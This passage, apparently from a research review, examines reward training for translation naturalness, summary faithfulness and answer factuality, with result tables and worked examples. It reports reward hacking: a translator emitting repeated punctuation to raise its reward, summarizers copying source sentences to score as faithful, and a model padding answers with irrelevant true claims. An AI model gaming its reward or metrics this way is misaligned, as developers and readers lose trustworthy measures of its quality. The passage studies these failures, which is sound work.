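The reward was zero if the classifier's score was below 0.5 or COMET's was below 0.85, so even a highly idiomatic sentence received no reward if its COMET score was 0.84. During this training, the system also kept learning to imitate the human translations.

| System | MetricX (lower is better) | COMET-KIWI | Classified as human | Vocabulary diversity |
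|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 2.66 | 80.4 | 18.9% | 90.4 |
| Accuracy reward only | 2.64 | 80.7 | 19.1% | 90.9 |
| Naturalness reward only | 2.67 | 80.2 | 24.7% | 91.2 |
| Both rewards | 2.63 | 80.6 | 33.4% | 93.3 |
| Both rewards, no further imitation | 3.06 | 79.6 | 52.2% | 92.4 |

Training with both rewards made the translations more natural without lowering their scores on either of two accuracy metrics, which Lai and colleagues had not used in training. When they removed the imitation, the classifier labeled more than half of the output as human work, but accuracy dropped.

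The standard of naturalness also mattered. Combining COMET with a classifier that favored text originally written in Dutch over human translations worsened the MetricX score to 2.83. The classifier's standard is close to that of Flamich and colleagues, whose theorem predicts a conflict between naturalness and accuracy.

In one test sentence, the original system translated "community hikes" into Dutch as country offices. The reward-trained system wrote "gemeenschapshikes", a literal compound that keeps the meaning but hardly sounds like Dutch. The human translator chose a word for group outings. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no large-scale human evaluation, so their evidence consists of metrics and a few inspected examples.

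The system also learned to exploit its reward. Some of the training books contained strings of repeated punctuation, and reward training made the system produce them more often, so the researchers deleted them from the finished translations.

### Copying as a shortcut

A summarizer can avoid fabrication by copying its source. Maynez and colleagues warned in 2020 that entailment scores are easy to game because a document always entails its own first sentence. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) reports that, among systems trained on the same news data, those that copied more also scored higher on every faithfulness metric in the comparison.

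Training on human choices can also reward copying. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), models trained on people's choices between summaries ended up copying whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. The starting model already copied sometimes, and raters rewarded the copies because they were accurate. According to the paper, the model "degenerated to copying" but at least did not state falsehoods. When the same training started from a model that had already learned to summarize, the rates were 6% and 30%. The raters evidently did not reward plausible fabrication over dull accuracy, perhaps because copied sentences are easy to check.

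*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) finds that models still exploit faithfulness rewards by copying, and that common defenses only move the problem elsewhere. It proposes scoring each sentence separately and giving no credit for sentences that the model copied or that have no content.

Only Song and colleagues measured copying in the summarization experiments above. On a scale where higher numbers mean more new wording, their model scored 0.696 before DPO and 0.691 after, so copying does not explain the gain in faithfulness. Supervised training on the best available summaries lowered the score to 0.588. Ye and colleagues reported no measure of copying, so some of BART's large improvement may come from it.

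### Missing and irrelevant detail

A model can also avoid errors by writing less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, where they trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to answer open questions. Their experiment, like F-DPO, concerns factuality. A checker split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence.

For DPO, they used only pairs in which the chosen answer was clearly more accurate and the two lengths differed by no more than about 10%. Otherwise, the accurate answers would usually have been the shorter ones, and the model would have learned to be brief. For reinforcement learning, they scored an answer with *F* correct claims out of *T* as follows:

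$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{a judge prefers it to the original model's answer}]$$

The terms reward accuracy, detail and relevance. Averaged over six sets of questions, these were the results:

| Training | Claims that were correct | Correct claims per answer | Preferred to original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| DPO with matched lengths | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
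| Accuracy reward | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

When the model was rewarded for accuracy and detail, its answers scored highest on both but were the least popular. It had learned to pad its answers. In an early trial, when the researchers asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

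The formula rewards padding. An answer with 27 correct claims out of 40 scores 0.66 for accuracy, and adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises that to 0.73. The relevance term, with $\mu = 0.1$, removes this incentive if the added claims make the judge prefer the original model's answer, because the loss of 0.1 outweighs the gain of 0.07.

A source document limits this kind of padding but does not prevent it. A summarizer rewarded for faithful detail could add many minor points from a long report, all supported by the report.

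Chen and colleagues used a smaller judge during training and GPT-4o for the final comparisons, which reduces the risk that the model only learned to score well with one judge. They did not validate the results with human evaluation. They cite an estimate that checking a single long answer by hand costs about $4.

### Whether readers prefer the result

None of these experiments asked people which output they preferred overall; the annotators and clinicians rated separate qualities. The closest substitute is a test in which Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare summaries. On Reddit posts, it chose summaries from their metric-trained models over those from the same models before training only 41% to 47% of the time. It chose them over summaries from models trained on human choices 39% to 43% of the time, although the models trained on human choices scored lower for faithfulness on AlignScore.

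The judge mostly cited detail as the reason for its choices. The metric-trained models had reduced the risk of error by leaving things out, and the judge preferred summaries that included more. Many of the extra details may have been correct, so the judge was not necessarily favoring fabrication. But if a developer trained one of these faithful summarizers further on such overall choices, the training would again reward detail, including any invented detail that the judge failed to notice.
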